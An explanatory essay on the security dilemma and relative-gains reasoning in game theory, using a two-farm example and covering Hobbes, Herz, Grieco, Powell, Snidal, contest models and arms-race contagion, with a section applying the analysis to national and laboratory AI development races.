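# How insecurity turns neutral actors into competitors

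## What does it mean for security to depend on outperforming others?

Security depends on outperforming others when an actor is safe only while it stays ahead of them. A rival's gain then makes the actor less safe, so parties with no quarrel can begin to compete, arm themselves or sabotage one another. Political scientists call the best-studied form, between states, the security dilemma. Similar reasoning appears in accounts of firms, employees and ethnic groups, and more recently of the companies and governments developing artificial intelligence.

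If two families farm the same valley with no police within a day's ride, whichever has more fighters could drive the other out. Even if neither wants the other's land, each is safe only while it is the stronger, and they cannot both be the stronger. If each starts with five fighters and the upstream family hires two guards against cattle thieves, the downstream family sees seven fighters against its five. It cannot check why the guards were hired, and they could fight neighbours as well as thieves, so it hires three. The upstream family, now outnumbered eight to seven, hires again, and both families spend money on wages that they would have spent on barns.

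Both families are neutral actors, meaning they have no wish to harm others and would cooperate if they were sure of their own safety. They can be neutral without liking each other or giving anything up for each other.

### Absolute and relative payoffs

A payoff is the value an actor places on an outcome. Say an upstream family and a downstream family each harvest 100 bushels a year, and a shared irrigation ditch would raise their harvests to 120 and 150 bushels, respectively. In absolute terms, the families would gain 20 and 50 bushels. The situation is positive-sum, meaning that the total grows and both can gain.

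A relative payoff values an outcome by how it compares with another actor's outcome as well as by its own size. The ditch leaves the upstream family 30 bushels behind a neighbour it used to equal, and the neighbour can spend the surplus on guards. If only the gap mattered, the ditch would be worth minus 30 to one family and plus 30 to the other, which makes the situation zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most cases are less extreme, and depend on how much of a rival's gain an actor counts as its own loss. This weight, k, is 0 when the actor is indifferent to the rival's outcome and 1 when the game is zero-sum. As k rises, the same ditch can go from a good idea to a threat, even if the soil and water stay the same.

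### How safety comes to depend on rank

The danger in the valley is that the stronger family could attack and no court or police force would stop it, even if nobody is planning an attack now. How much a small lead matters depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis put this balance at the centre of his account of when the security dilemma is severe. Five hands behind a good wall can hold off eight, so the weaker family is safe too. Without the wall, a promise of peace does not help much because of a commitment problem, which is the inability to make a promise credible when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. The downstream family may mean its promise today, but its heirs may break it once they have twenty hands against five.

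Rank can also decide who is safe when nobody has a weapon, if there isn't enough of something for everyone who needs it. Suppose the valley's spring can water only one of two farms in a dry year, and the family with the senior claim draws first. Seniority is a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others do. The families are rivals for the water even if each is certain that the other is friendly, because one farm will still go dry. A second spring or an agreement to share the loss would help.

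Security can also depend on outperforming others when a third party keeps only the best performer. For example, a landlord who owns both farms might renew only the lease of the family with the bigger harvest. An investor who will fund only one of two start-ups creates the same situation, as does an employer who dismisses whoever sells least, or an electorate with one seat to fill. The neighbour poses no danger and water may be plentiful, but a family that harvests 120 bushels still loses its home if the neighbour harvests 150. Spoiling the neighbour's crop would protect the family's lease just as well as improving its own. But the landlord created the scarcity and could end it by renewing the lease of every family that harvests at least 100 bushels.

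These pressures often occur together. A government that falls behind a rival may fear both invasion and defeat at the next election, and reducing one fear may not reduce the other.

### Nash equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these situations precisely. In a payoff table, the rows are one player's choices, the columns are the other's, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

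The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, puts two men in a rowing boat, one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars and a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If one man does not row, the other will row them both home. If one does row, the other prefers to row as well and get there faster. Ranking the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) gives a table like this:

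| | Other rows | Other rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Row** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Rest** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Cooperation is easy here because the only equilibrium is for both men to row. If one stops, his payoff drops from 4 to 3, and in every other cell at least one man would do better by starting to row.

Take away the dinner, so that each man would sooner rest whatever the other does, and the boat holds a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom gains by confessing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the usual credit for discovering the game goes to Merrill Flood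 and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. For the two families, with defection meaning to arm, it looks like this:

| | Neighbour stays unarmed | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arm** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the neighbour stays unarmed, arming yields 4 instead of 3. If the neighbour arms, it yields 2 instead of 1. So both arm, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3. Neutral actors can have these payoffs without wanting conquest, provided that being level with the neighbour is not good enough. Each family then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as being ahead, being level without paying for guards, being level and paying for them, and being behind.

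In a stag hunt, cooperation is best if the other cooperates, and defection is best if it does not. The story goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can slip away and catch a hare alone:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two Nash equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and everyone prefers the first. Yet good hunters with no ill will can settle on hare. Let p be the probability one hunter assigns to the other staying at his post. Hunting stag is then worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so stag is the better choice only if p is above three quarters. As Skyrms pointed out in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a cautious hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either will hunt hare. With more partners, each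 has to be more reliable. If a hunt needs ten others, each deciding independently, and one deserter ruins it, each must be about 97 per cent reliable for stag to be the better choice at the same payoffs.

The two games call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, assurance is enough, because a hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma, a family would arm even if it were sure its neighbour would not, because it would get 4 instead of 3. Which game the valley resembles depends largely on whether two equally strong neighbours are safe from each other. If they are, perhaps because walls are cheap, each can accept parity and needs only to trust the other to stop there. If only the stronger is safe, trusting a neighbour about this year's guards does not help.

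Repetition can turn one game into the other. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and supposes that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until someone defects, and defect ever after, earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. A player who always defects against such a partner collects 4 once and then 2 a round, for a total of 7. Cheating no longer pays against a cooperator. But two constant defectors earn 5 each, and someone who tries cooperation against a constant defector gets only 4, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium as well. The result is a stag hunt. A future together makes cooperation possible for the two families, and each still has to believe that the other will take the chance. (With these payoffs, if the chance of another round falls below one half, even that goes, and constant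 defection is again the better choice whatever the other does.)

### Hobbes, Butterfield and Herz

The idea is much older than the tables. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) find it in Thucydides, who wrote in the fifth century BCE that Athens' growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta led to the war between them.

Thomas Hobbes set out the steps in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. He argued that people are so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody can rely on his own strength. He named three causes of quarrel: competition makes people fight for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Distrust leads to what he called "anticipation", which means mastering others first, until no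 remaining power is great enough to be dangerous. He thought this was the most reasonable way to be safe. War in his sense includes the whole time in which people are known to be ready to fight, so the two families would be at war well before anyone fired a shot.

Hobbes wrote that people who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to expand because some others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Most people are neutral in this account, but the few who aren't make it fatal for the rest to stand still.

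The British historian Herbert Butterfield argued in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that a great war may need no "special criminal". Once passions have cooled, he wrote, historians often find two sides that were each half right, caught in a predicament that set them against each other. He accepted that ordinary greed and wilfulness also played a part but, as Booth and Wheeler explain, he stressed a failure of imagination. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot imagine the fear they arouse in others, so they read the other side's precautions as hostility.

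The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to groups living side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to escape theirs. This makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the process has no natural end. Most writers have since used the term for a situation in which the steps one actor takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Booth and Wheeler would restrict it to the hard choice leaders face when they cannot be sure of another's motives, and call the spiral that may follow a "security paradox".

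According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed. Scholars have not settled how general the security dilemma is. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in it and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

### Fear compared with greed, hatred and ideology

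An insecure actor can behave exactly like a greedy or hateful one. It arms, blocks its neighbour's projects and may strike first. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what the actor would do if its safety were certain. If a reliable sheriff came to the valley, a neutral family would dismiss its guards. A family that covets its neighbour's pasture would keep looking for a way to get it, and one that hates its neighbour would still accept losses to ruin it. A family at odds with its neighbour over religion would keep trying to convert it, but might be happy to live beside a stronger neighbour of its own faith. A family that is only frightened would not be reassured by a shared faith if its neighbour had eight hands to its seven.

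The ditch example shows the difference between fear and greed more clearly. A family that cared only about the size of its own harvest would dig at once to gain 20 bushels, but the frightened family may refuse. Insecurity can make people turn down wealth that greed alone would have them take, which is one reason to treat insecurity as a separate cause of conflict.

Martin Wight, a British theorist of international relations, made a similar distinction in *Gain, Fear and Glory*, where he separated the pursuit of material gain, the response to fear, and the wish for glory or for the prestige of a doctrine. He thought fear was the prime motive in international politics, and he defined it as "a rational apprehension of contingent evil", a reasoned judgement about harm that might happen. Real conflicts mix these motives, and the mixture changes over time. In Wight's picture of the Hobbesian predicament,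 "honest and decent men" have already done each other a long series of injuries, so they have reasons for resentment as well as fear. A sheriff who arrived at that point would have to deal with the resentment as well as the number of guards.

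## How does concern for relative position turn partners into competitors?

Suppose the two families in the valley also share a dyke that keeps the river off their fields. If both work on it, each harvests 4 cartloads of grain. If only one works on it, the dyke is weaker. The family that stays home then harvests 3 cartloads, and the family that works harvests 2 because it lost days in its own fields. If neither works on it, the river floods both farms and each saves 1 cartload.

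| | Neighbour works | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Stay home** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in Skyrms's rowing boat, but here they measure grain instead of only ranking the outcomes. Working is a dominant choice, meaning that a family gets more grain by working whatever its neighbour does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour works, and 2 instead of 1 if the neighbour stays home. The families therefore don't need trust, a contract or a sheriff to keep the dyke up.

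### When a neighbour's harvest counts as a loss

Now suppose each family values an outcome at its own harvest minus k times its neighbour's. If both work, the outcome is worth 4 − 4k to each. If only one works, it is worth 2 − 3k to that family and 3 − 2k to the one that stays home. If neither works, it is worth 1 − k to each.

Against a neighbour who works, staying home is better when 3 − 2k is more than 4 − 4k, which means when k is above 1/2. Against a neighbour who stays home, it is better when 1 − k is more than 2 − 3k, and that also means k above 1/2. So once k passes 1/2, staying home is dominant, although every harvest in the first table is exactly what it was. One family's values at four levels of k look like this:

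| k | Both work | Only the neighbour works | Only this family works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The threshold is 1/2 because a family that stays home loses 1 cartload and its neighbour loses 2. The family stays home when k times its neighbour's loss is bigger than its own. By the same rule, the upstream family refuses to dig the irrigation ditch once k passes 0.4, because it would lose 20 bushels by refusing and its neighbour would lose 50. For a given gain to itself, an insecure actor therefore drops a project at a lower k the more the project helps its partner.

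When k is between 1/2 and 1, the families are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both working is worth 4(1 − k) to each and neither working is worth 1 − k, so each prefers that both work. Yet each stays home and harvests 1 cartload when it could have had 4. At k = 1 the game is zero-sum. Both working and neither working are each worth 0 to them, so neither family would gain from an agreement to repair the dyke. Above 1 they would prefer the flood, which looks more like hatred than fear. At k = 1.5, for example, both working is worth −2 to each and neither working is worth −0.5.

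One frightened family is enough to do most of the damage. If one family has a k of 3/4 and the other a k of 0, the first stays home and the second keeps working, because it still gets 2 cartloads by working and only 1 by staying home. The harvests fall from 4 and 4 to 3 and 2. The second family has lost half its grain to a neighbour who wished it no harm, but the payoffs so far give it no reason to retaliate. It will start staying home too only if the experience raises its own k.

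The game changes directly from easy cooperation to a prisoner's dilemma because of the particular numbers used here. If a family that works alone harvests 1.5 cartloads instead of 2, staying home becomes the better reply to an idle neighbour when k reaches 1/4, but the better reply to a working neighbour only when k reaches 2/5. Between those values, the families are in a stag hunt. Each does better by working if the other works, so assurance can solve the problem. When concern for rank is stronger than that, each does better by staying home whatever the other does, and assurance no longer helps.

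### Grieco's formula

A version of this arithmetic was at the centre of a long dispute in international relations. Realists held that the lack of any authority above states pushes them towards conflict. Liberal institutionalists accepted the premise and argued that international institutions could help states to cooperate all the same. Joseph Grieco answered for the realists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He called states "defensive positionalists", whose basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, and he wrote a state's utility as

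U = V − K(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and K is a "coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs".

Multiplying out gives (1 + K)V − KW. Dividing by 1 + K changes the units but none of the choices, and leaves V − kW, with k = K/(1 + K). K = 1 gives k = 1/2, and K = 3 gives k = 3/4. In the valley, work on the dyke stops once K passes 1, because a family then cares more about a one-cartload gap than about a cartload of grain. However large K grows, k stays below 1, so Grieco's states always have something to gain from a deal that benefits both equally. Even the strongest version of his realism therefore does not describe a zero-sum world.

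Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is milder than his claim that a state will decline to join an arrangement, or will leave it, if its partners gain relatively more. Lieshout takes a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, with K at 0.7. The first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should accept the deal even though it gains 35 less. It would refuse only if K were above about 0.71. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state may dislike an ally gaining far more from an alliance than it does, and still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

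The formula also fits the word "defensive" poorly, because under it a state gains as much from being ahead as it loses from being behind. This changes the outcome of the dyke game. Suppose a family minds falling behind but takes no comfort in a lead. Against a neighbour who works, it compares 4 with 3 and goes on working, however large K is. Against one who stays home, it compares 2 − K with 1 and stays home if K is above 1, which makes the game a stag hunt. Purely defensive families can therefore keep the dyke up if each trusts the other to work, but families who are safer the further ahead they get cannot. *Cooperation under comparison* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026) starts from the one-sided version, in a model of cooperation among people who dislike being relatively worse off. Which version fits depends on whether two equal neighbours are safe from each other, the same condition that separated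 the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma when the families were hiring guards.

### Where the concern comes from

Grieco's formula takes K as given, and a model that assumes actors want to be ahead will easily produce rivalry. In a 1991 article, Robert Powell tried to do without that assumption. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains Powell's strategy with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that all firms maximise profit, and they use market structure to explain why monopolists behave differently from firms under perfect competition. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute payoffs, but how much they would lose by fighting varies. If those losses are small enough for force to be worth using, a state that gains less today may be defeated by its partner later, so it turns down unequal deals. If the losses are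 too large, the same state accepts such deals.

A much simpler calculation than Powell's illustrates the idea. Suppose neither family cares about the other's harvest in itself, and each values its own farm at 40 cartloads of grain. If the two fight, the loser forfeits its farm. Each has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its farm when they are evenly matched, and each extra cartload one family has over the other raises its chance by 5 percentage points, because grain feeds guards.

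If a fight is certain, a family that works alongside its neighbour can expect 4 cartloads plus half of 40, or 24. If it stays home while the neighbour works, it harvests only 3 but has a 55 per cent chance of winning the fight, so it can expect 3 + 22 = 25 and stays home. If the chance of a fight is one in four, the family works, because it can then expect 4 + 30 + 5 = 39, compared with 3 + 30 + 5.5 = 38.5 from staying home. The two choices are equal when the chance of a fight is one half.

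The general expression is Grieco's formula, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. K is the chance of a fight, times the effect of one unit of lead on the odds of winning, times what the loser forfeits. In this example, K is twice the chance of a fight, so K reaches 1, and k reaches 1/2, when that chance is 50%. The same product applies to the landlord who keeps only the tenant with the bigger harvest. The "fight" is then certain, and what matters is how much an extra cartload improves a tenant's chance of keeping the lease.

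So k can rise and fall. A good wall lowers it by reducing the effect of a lead on the odds of winning, and a rule that the loser keeps half its land lowers it by reducing the stake. Either would get the families back to work on the dyke, even if they liked each other no more than before. This reasoning also gives some support to another of Lieshout's claims, that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps. If one family has fifty fighters and the other five, one more cartload on either side hardly changes who would win.

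Miller concludes that scholars in the old debate about whether states pursue absolute or relative gains mistook an effect for a cause. Powell made this point in a 1994 review of the debate, arguing that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the security dilemma and the offence-defence balance, and so is an outcome to explain. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignores other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. That seems right, since prestige and resentment can also make people mind a neighbour's success. But this sensitivity (K) should fall as danger falls if danger is its source, and may persist if it comes from wounded pride.

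The same reasoning weakens the result that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Miller objects that the usual repeated game offers the same choices in every round, while international politics does not. If one side can eliminate the other, there may be no second round in which to punish the attacker. Miller's example is the mafia, which kills informers. The prospect of future rounds therefore helps only actors who expect to survive to play them.

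Miller, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, also makes the stronger claim that all gains from bargaining are relative. If two states divide a dollar, or a stretch of border, more for one is less for the other. Miller counts any benefits that follow, such as the goodwill after China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, as a dividend and not as part of the division. The claim is true of whatever the parties are dividing, but it does not cover the dyke, because the families' choices determine how much grain there is. The families compete only because of k, whereas two states dividing a dollar would compete even if both were perfectly safe.

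### More than two actors

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. The dyke game shows why it might. A family that stays home while its one neighbour works gains a lead of 1 cartload over that neighbour. But its own harvest drops from 4 cartloads to 3, so it also falls 1 cartload behind every other farm in the district that still cooperates. The gain and the loss cancel out if there is only one such farm, but with two or more, a family that cares only about its average lead over everyone else does better by working.

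Grieco replied in the 1993 exchange that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal answered with a further proof meant to show that his central result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to. The equal weighting in the dyke calculation is open to question, because a family that fears only one neighbour will give that neighbour's harvest the same weight however many peaceful farms lie downriver. Having more actors reduces concern for relative position when any of them could be a threat, or when a lead over one rival is no use against the rest. It does so much less when two great powers watch each other and disregard everyone else.

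Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenges the result on different grounds. He argues that it rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions, and that states care about percentage gains. For example, if a state with 100 units of power and a state with 50 each gain 10, the gap between them is still 50, but the stronger state goes from having twice as much power to having about 1.8 times as much. If the stronger state cares about ratios, it would see these equal gains as a relative loss.

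Having few players may also favour those who care about rank. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) compares ordinary Nash equilibrium with the preferences that would survive an evolutionary process among a few players, such as countries in one confined region. Players with the surviving preferences reject a wider range of peaceful divisions and fight instead. When there are few players, one can come out ahead of the average by accepting a small loss to inflict a large one on a rival, which gets harder as the number of players grows. So k could become common without anyone reasoning about future wars, because those who ignored their rank had disappeared.

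### What a contest for rank costs

So far the families have lost grain by not cooperating, but they can also lose it by competing. Suppose they both want a meadow worth V, and each spends on guards, lawyers or gifts to the magistrate. If one spends x and the other y, the first gets the meadow with probability x/(x + y), its share of the total spending. Both lose what they spend, whoever wins. Economists usually associate this kind of contest with Gordon Tullock.

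The first family's expected payoff is Vx/(x + y) − x. An extra unit of spending raises its expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)² and costs 1, so it keeps spending until the two are equal. The families are in the same position, so in equilibrium x = y. The condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4.

For a meadow worth 100 cartloads, each side spends 25, so together they use up half the meadow's value. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same as if they had tossed a coin, but its expected gain is 50 − 25 = 25 cartloads instead of 50.

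They could agree to spend only 10 each, and each could then expect a payoff of 40. But if one keeps to 10, the other does best by spending about 22, which gives it a 68 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 47. The one that kept to the agreement can then expect only about 22. They end up spending 25 each because, at that level, neither can gain by changing what it spends.

With n contestants, the same calculation gives spending of V(n − 1)/n² each and V(n − 1)/n in total. Five families fighting over the meadow spend 80 cartloads between them. Ten spend 90, or 9 each for a one-in-ten chance at 100, so each expects to come out 1 cartload ahead. This makes Snidal's argument less reassuring. Having more actors can make each one less worried about any one partner's gains, but if there is still only one meadow, together they spend more of its value fighting over it.

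These contestants care only about their own payoffs. If each of two contestants also subtracts k times the rival's payoff from its own, each spends (1 + k)V/4. Together they use up three quarters of the prize at k = 1/2 and all of it at k = 1. Concern for rank therefore reduces their payoffs twice, once when they neglect the dyke and again when they compete for the meadow. Spending also rises when small leads are more decisive. If spending twice as much as a rival gives four-to-one odds instead of two-to-one, each family spends V/2 even when k is 0, and together they use up the whole prize.

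The calculation assumes that the spending has no other benefit. But guards might also catch cattle thieves, and a farmer who wants to outdo a neighbour may breed better wheat. The waste in a real contest depends on how much of the effort would have been worth making anyway.

Insecurity can also make peace less valuable. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states that arm to deter others whose territorial aims they cannot be sure of. The cost of arming lowers the value of the status quo, which makes other states less secure and leads to more arming. The meadow is a crude illustration. If the families must compete for its yield every year, each nets 25 a year. A single fight at even odds that settled the matter for good, at a cost to each side equivalent to 20 a year, would be worth 50 − 20 = 30 a year. The families would never choose that over sharing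 the meadow without guards, which is worth 50, but it starts to look reasonable once they are paying for guards and netting only 25.

### A rivalry coefficient for AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the same form to describe the AI arms race. The paper is mainly about the gap between what AI systems can do and what people have the resources to check, but a short passage on geopolitics treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies. Each economy's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. This coefficient plays the same role as k, but it applies to capability instead of payoffs.

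Catalini and colleagues then assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. An economy that pauses to improve safety loses relative security if its opponent does not pause, so both reduce alignment to the minimum viable level, below what would be best for the world. They conclude that this "structurally locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium", and they apply the same inequality to competing AI laboratories.

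The conclusion may be true, but it barely depends on ψ. Take an economy that can reach a capability of 10 at full speed or 6 if it is careful. Full speed adds 4 to its security whatever the rival does, and whether ψ is 0, 0.5 or 5. An economy with no rival would also choose full speed, because the security formula leaves out the harm from misaligned AI and so includes no reason to slow down. Catalini and colleagues defend the omission by saying that the risk of domination is immediate and the risk of misalignment "prospective", but that is a judgement about how much weight to give a disaster, and it produces the result they attribute to rivalry.

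The game is also not always a prisoner's dilemma. If both economies race, each has a security of 10(1 − ψ), and if both are careful, 6(1 − ψ). When ψ is 0.5, these are 5 and 3, so both are better off racing and there is no dilemma. Both are better off being careful only when ψ is above 1. At 1.5, for example, the figures are −5 and −3. ψ can be that high if attack is so much easier than defence that a rival's capability threatens an economy more than its own protects it. To argue that the economies face a dilemma, one therefore needs a reason to think ψ is above 1, not merely above zero. The formula also doesn't produce an arms race in the usual sense, because neither side's best speed depends on the other's.

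Rivalry does matter if the payoffs include the disaster and the weight k applies to those payoffs. Suppose each unit of capability that an economy gains by neglecting safety is worth 1 to it and does 1.5 of expected damage to both economies. An economy with k at 0 holds back because it would lose 0.5 per unit by racing. An economy with k at 1/2 races because it counts half of its rival's damage as a gain, which brings its payoff to 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. If both race, each loses 2 per unit. In this example, an economy races once k exceeds 1/3. At k = 1 the shared damage cancels out, so a purely positional actor would race towards any disaster that hurt its rival equally. On these assumptions, the result that Catalini and colleagues describe does follow from rivalry, but only for some combinations of k and damage. If each unit did less than 1 of damage, even an economy with no interest in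 its rank would race.

Models of AI developers that include a risk of disaster explore those combinations in more detail, and not all of them lead to a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Letting each government verify that the other is holding back could be enough to stop the race.

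## Why do actors who only want to be safe arm against each other?

Two families who want only to be safe may still hire guards, because neither knows what the other will do. Suppose guards are so expensive that each family likes it best when nobody hires any, which makes their choice a stag hunt:

| | Neighbour stays unarmed | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Arm** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

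Let p be the probability that the neighbour stays unarmed. Staying unarmed is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying unarmed is better only if 4p is more than 2 + p, that is, if p is above 2/3. A family that puts the chance at 60 per cent can expect 2.4 from staying unarmed and 2.6 from arming. So it arms, although it thinks its neighbour is probably peaceful and would prefer a valley without guards.

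The threshold is how sure a family must be that its neighbour will stay peaceful before it is better off unarmed, and it depends on how much the family would lose from each of two mistakes. If it trusts a neighbour who arms, it gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. If it arms against a peaceful neighbour, it gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 1), or about 67 per cent. If staying unarmed beside an armed neighbour meant death, with a payoff of −10, the loss from misplaced trust would be 12 and the family would have to be 92 per cent sure. If a strong barn door raised that payoff to 1.5, the loss would be 0.5 and the family would have to be only 33 per cent sure.

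Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the harm a state would suffer from misplaced trust drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could stay calm about disturbances on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and might not survive waiting that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb also depended on how much harm misplaced trust would do. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would mean near-certain catastrophe.

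Even an actor with friendly neighbours has reasons to keep p low. The other side may misunderstand the situation, or may defect because it doubts some third party. Leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors. Jervis also found a case in which the planners seem not to have considered mutual restraint. In a 1903 memorandum, British army planners compared three possibilities for railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. They favoured building, and left out the possibility that neither country would build, which would have saved both the money.

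### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

So far p has been one family's guess. It is harder to keep p high when each family must also guess what the other is guessing. Suppose the families in a large district differ in how nervous they are, and each knows how nervous it is but not how nervous its neighbour is. Ten per cent always arm. The rest stay unarmed only if they are sure enough that their neighbour will too. Twenty per cent of all families need to be at least 95 per cent sure, 30 per cent need to be at least 75 per cent sure, and 40 per cent need to be at least 50 per cent sure.

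| Round | Families known to arm | Best possible chance of an unarmed neighbour | Families who now arm as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | the 20% who need 95% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | the 30% who need 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | the 40% who need 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | none left |

This can happen before any family sees a guard, because each can work through the rounds in its head. By the end everyone arms, although 90 per cent of families prefer mutual restraint. If neighbours are matched at random, both families prefer it in 81 per cent of pairs. Each family still believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour is an aggressor, but it expects non-aggressors to arm out of fear.

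A simple version of the argument in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) uses a game in which peace without new weapons is worth 0 to each side. A side that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. Arming costs c, which differs between actors and which each actor keeps private. Being the only one to arm brings a small gain μ. A side that thinks its rival will arm with probability q should therefore arm if c is less than qd + (1 − q)μ.

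Suppose an unarmed actor loses 10 if its rival arms (d = 10), an armed actor gains 0.08 if its rival does not (μ = 0.08), and the cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only actors with a cost below 0.08, or 1 per cent of them, would arm against a rival who was certain not to. But that 1 per cent creates an expected loss of 0.1 for anyone who stays unarmed, so actors with costs up to about 0.18 arm too, and the share rises to 2.2 per cent. This raises the expected loss again, which pushes the share to 3.8 per cent. It reaches 11 per cent after five rounds, 40 per cent after ten and everyone after fourteen.

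Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for universal arming the "multiplier condition". If F(c) is the share of actors whose cost of arming is c or less, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed opponent, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c at every level of cost. In other words, if everyone with a lower cost than yours arms, your expected loss from staying unarmed is at least as big as your cost of arming. When the condition holds, universal arming is the only equilibrium, even if only one actor in a million is a true aggressor.

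The number of aggressors therefore matters less than whether there are people at every level of nervousness between them and the calm majority. If 1 per cent had costs near zero and everyone else had costs between 4 and 8, nobody else would arm to avoid the expected loss of 0.1. In the district above, the fear would also stop spreading at once if the 20 per cent were content to be 90 per cent sure. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which has only greedy states and security seekers. With nobody in between, security seekers have no reason to arm as long as greedy states are rare enough.

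The result requires actors to reason many rounds ahead. Someone who thought only five rounds ahead in the example would put the chance of an armed rival at 11 per cent and might well stay unarmed. Both sides' costs must also be private, because the contagion cannot start if one side's are public. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought it farfetched that two states would miss an outcome both preferred if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk.

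Every actor gains if its rival stays unarmed, so every actor has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which even costless, unenforceable messages carry information. Peaceful actors announce that they are doves, and so do the most aggressive, who hope to find an unarmed victim. Those who are only fairly tough announce that they are hawks, because they most want to know what the other side will do. Two hawks then stay unarmed, a hawk and a dove both arm, and two doves stay unarmed unless one of them is lying. Without these announcements, fear spreads from the aggressors to the fairly tough, and from them to the peaceful majority. The announcements interrupt this by separating the fairly tough from the doves. If aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost nothing.

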